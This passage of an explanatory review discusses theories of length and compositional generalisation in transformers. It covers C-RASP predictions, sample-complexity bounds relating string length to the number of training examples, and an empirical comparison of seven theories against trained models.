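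Suppose one algorithm solves the task at every length and uses positions only in local or repeating patterns. The complexity of the learner's choices is then bounded, which leaves only finitely many possible algorithms. Each wrong algorithm fails on some input, so once *n*/2 is large enough to cover all those inputs, only correct algorithms remain and the chosen transformer works up to length *n*.

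The theorem doesn't give the training length at which this happens. It also assumes that the learner sees every possible shorter input and finds a solution close to the simplest one, and ordinary training guarantees neither.

The framework uses C-RASP, a programming language based on counting earlier tokens that meet a condition, to determine which tasks qualify. A C-RASP program can tell whether a string has more 1s than 0s by counting both and comparing the totals, so the theory predicts that transformers trained on this task will generalise to longer strings. It predicts that they will not generalise on parity, because C-RASP can't express whether a count is odd. *Born a Transformer -- Always a Transformer?* (2025) summarises the framework's experiments as showing that transformers generalised to longer inputs on tasks that a version of C-RASP can express, but not on the others.

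*Length Generalization for Transformers via Compression* (2026) cites a proof that no algorithm can calculate a sufficient training length for every C-RASP task. For a more limited version of C-RASP, the required length can grow exponentially. *Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers (And How to Overcome Them)* (2026) describes a related language, C*-RASP, whose guarantee also depends on an idealised learner and on training with ever longer inputs or larger vocabularies.

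### How much the training data must cover

*On Provable Length and Compositional Generalization* (Ahuja and Mansouri, 2024) proves that restricted versions of several architectures, including transformers, generalize to longer sequences and new combinations of tokens if the training data are sufficiently diverse. Proofs with weaker assumptions about the architecture's structure require more diverse data.

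The theorem assumes that the model can represent the true function. According to *A Theoretical Analysis of Provable Compositional Generalization in Neural Networks* (2025), it also requires the possible inputs to form a "regular closed" set, meaning roughly that they fill a continuous region with no isolated points. A finite vocabulary doesn't fill such a region, so a guarantee with this condition doesn't apply directly to text.

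*Quantitative Generalization Bounds for Multi-Layer Transformers* (Henry, Rizvi-Martel and Hahn, 2026) calculates how the number and length of training examples affect each other. One task is to recognise when a string has used all 15 letters of an alphabet. No string of 14 letters can do this, but a random string of 15 letters does it about three times in a million, and a random string of 50 letters about 60% of the time. A model can therefore learn more about the task from a few strings of 50 letters than from thousands of shorter ones.

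The theory covers transformers that store numbers at fixed precision and have no position encoding. As such a model reads a string, it can pass through only a limited number of stages and can never return to an earlier one. Henry and colleagues used this to show that if a trained model matches the target function on every string up to some length *C*, it also matches on all longer strings.

For random strings of up to *K* letters from an alphabet of *s* letters, they proved that, with high probability, the error on longer strings is at most

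constant / (*N* × *a*),

where *N* is the number of training strings. The quantity *a* is the chance of at least *C* successes in *K* independent trials that each succeed with probability 1/*s*. It is a lower bound on the chance that a string reaches the final stage. The table shows how many strings the bound requires for the same error when *s* = 2 and *C* = 10, relative to the number needed when *a* = 1:

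| Length of strings (*K*) | Chance (*a*) | Strings needed | Total letters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.001 | 1,024 | 10,240 |
| 15 | 0.15 | 6.6 | 99 |
| 20 | 0.59 | 1.7 | 34 |
| 40 | 1.00 | 1.0 | 40 |

Lengthening the strings from 10 to 20 letters reduces the total amount of text needed about 300-fold. Lengthening them further helps little, and the same amount of text is more useful as a larger number of strings. If *K* is below *C*, the bound gives no guarantee, however many strings there are.

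Henry and colleagues trained ordinary transformers on three kinds of task and tested them on strings five times the training length. As predicted, longer training strings often greatly reduced the number of training strings needed. The complexity of the target task also mattered much more than the size of the model. These results fit the long-addition experiments, where longer training sums helped more than additional short ones.

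Nobody can use the bound to choose how long a real model's training examples should be. One of its two formulas for *C* includes the number of values a stored number can take, raised to a power one greater than the size of an attention head. With 8-bit numbers and heads of size 64, that factor alone is about 10¹⁵⁶. The other formula can give a smaller result, but that result grows steeply with vocabulary size. The theory also uses idealised learners, such as one that draws random weights until a set fits all the training data.

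The benefit of long strings is compatible with the finding that RL needs easy problems, because the two kinds of training differ. Henry and colleagues give the learner correct answers, so what matters most is how much each example reveals about the task. In RL, the model has to produce a solution before it can learn from the reward, and a long problem teaches it little if it succeeds only by luck. Depth also differs from length in the chain task, where even the easiest problem includes every link of both chains.

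### Predictions compared with trained models

Altabaa, Schnabel and Tomlinson (2026), in *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test*, compared seven theories with the performance of trained transformers. For length generalization, they trained models on inputs of size 8 to 32 and tested them on sizes up to 256. They tried three model sizes and nine position encodings, with five runs of each combination. They counted a task as a success if any one model scored above 90% at every test size. For most tasks, they first adjusted the scores for guessing.

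C-RASP correctly predicted the outcome on 13 of 16 tasks, more than any other theory tested. The next best theory was correct on 10, and four others were correct on eight each. Models failed to extend on 10 of the 16 tasks, so predicting failure every time would also have been correct on 10. C-RASP was correct on eight of the nine tasks where it predicted failure and five of the seven where it predicted success.

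Many of the failures are weak evidence about extrapolation. In a separate experiment with one architecture, models barely learned six of the ten tasks even at small sizes. One of the six is parity, which C-RASP can't express. The resulting prediction of failure was correct, but the models couldn't even fit their training data, which suggests that the immediate obstacle was learning.

C-RASP's three mistakes are more informative. In two of them, it predicted success on tasks that involve tracking brackets nested up to a fixed depth. Models learned both tasks at every size when trained on that size, but did not generalize from short strings to long ones, which is the kind of failure a theory of length generalization should predict.

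C-RASP's third wrong prediction was on induction, a retrieval task in which the model finds an earlier occurrence of the current symbol and reports what came after it. C-RASP predicts failure because it counts tokens and can't look one up by its content. Yet 5 of the 27 combinations of model size and position encoding produced a model that extended to size 256. Altabaa and colleagues also proved that on some lookup tasks a C-RASP program must be exponentially larger than an equivalent single attention head. This weakness matters for composition because following a chain or tracking a state depends on such lookups.

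Chaining the lookups was much harder. Models learned to chain two only at the smallest size and never learned to chain three. They had to answer in one pass, so these results agree with the large data requirements that Yao and colleagues found for multi-hop questions.

None of the position encodings worked best on every task. Models with relative encodings extrapolated on single lookups, but only a model without position encoding extrapolated on matching brackets nested to any depth, and only in one of five runs of a single combination. A theory based only on the task can't predict these differences between encodings or runs.

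All seven theories describe a single forward pass, so they don't apply to models that write out their steps. At size 128, the best pretrained language models reliably solved only two of the tasks without reasoning, while GPT-5 with reasoning solved most of them.
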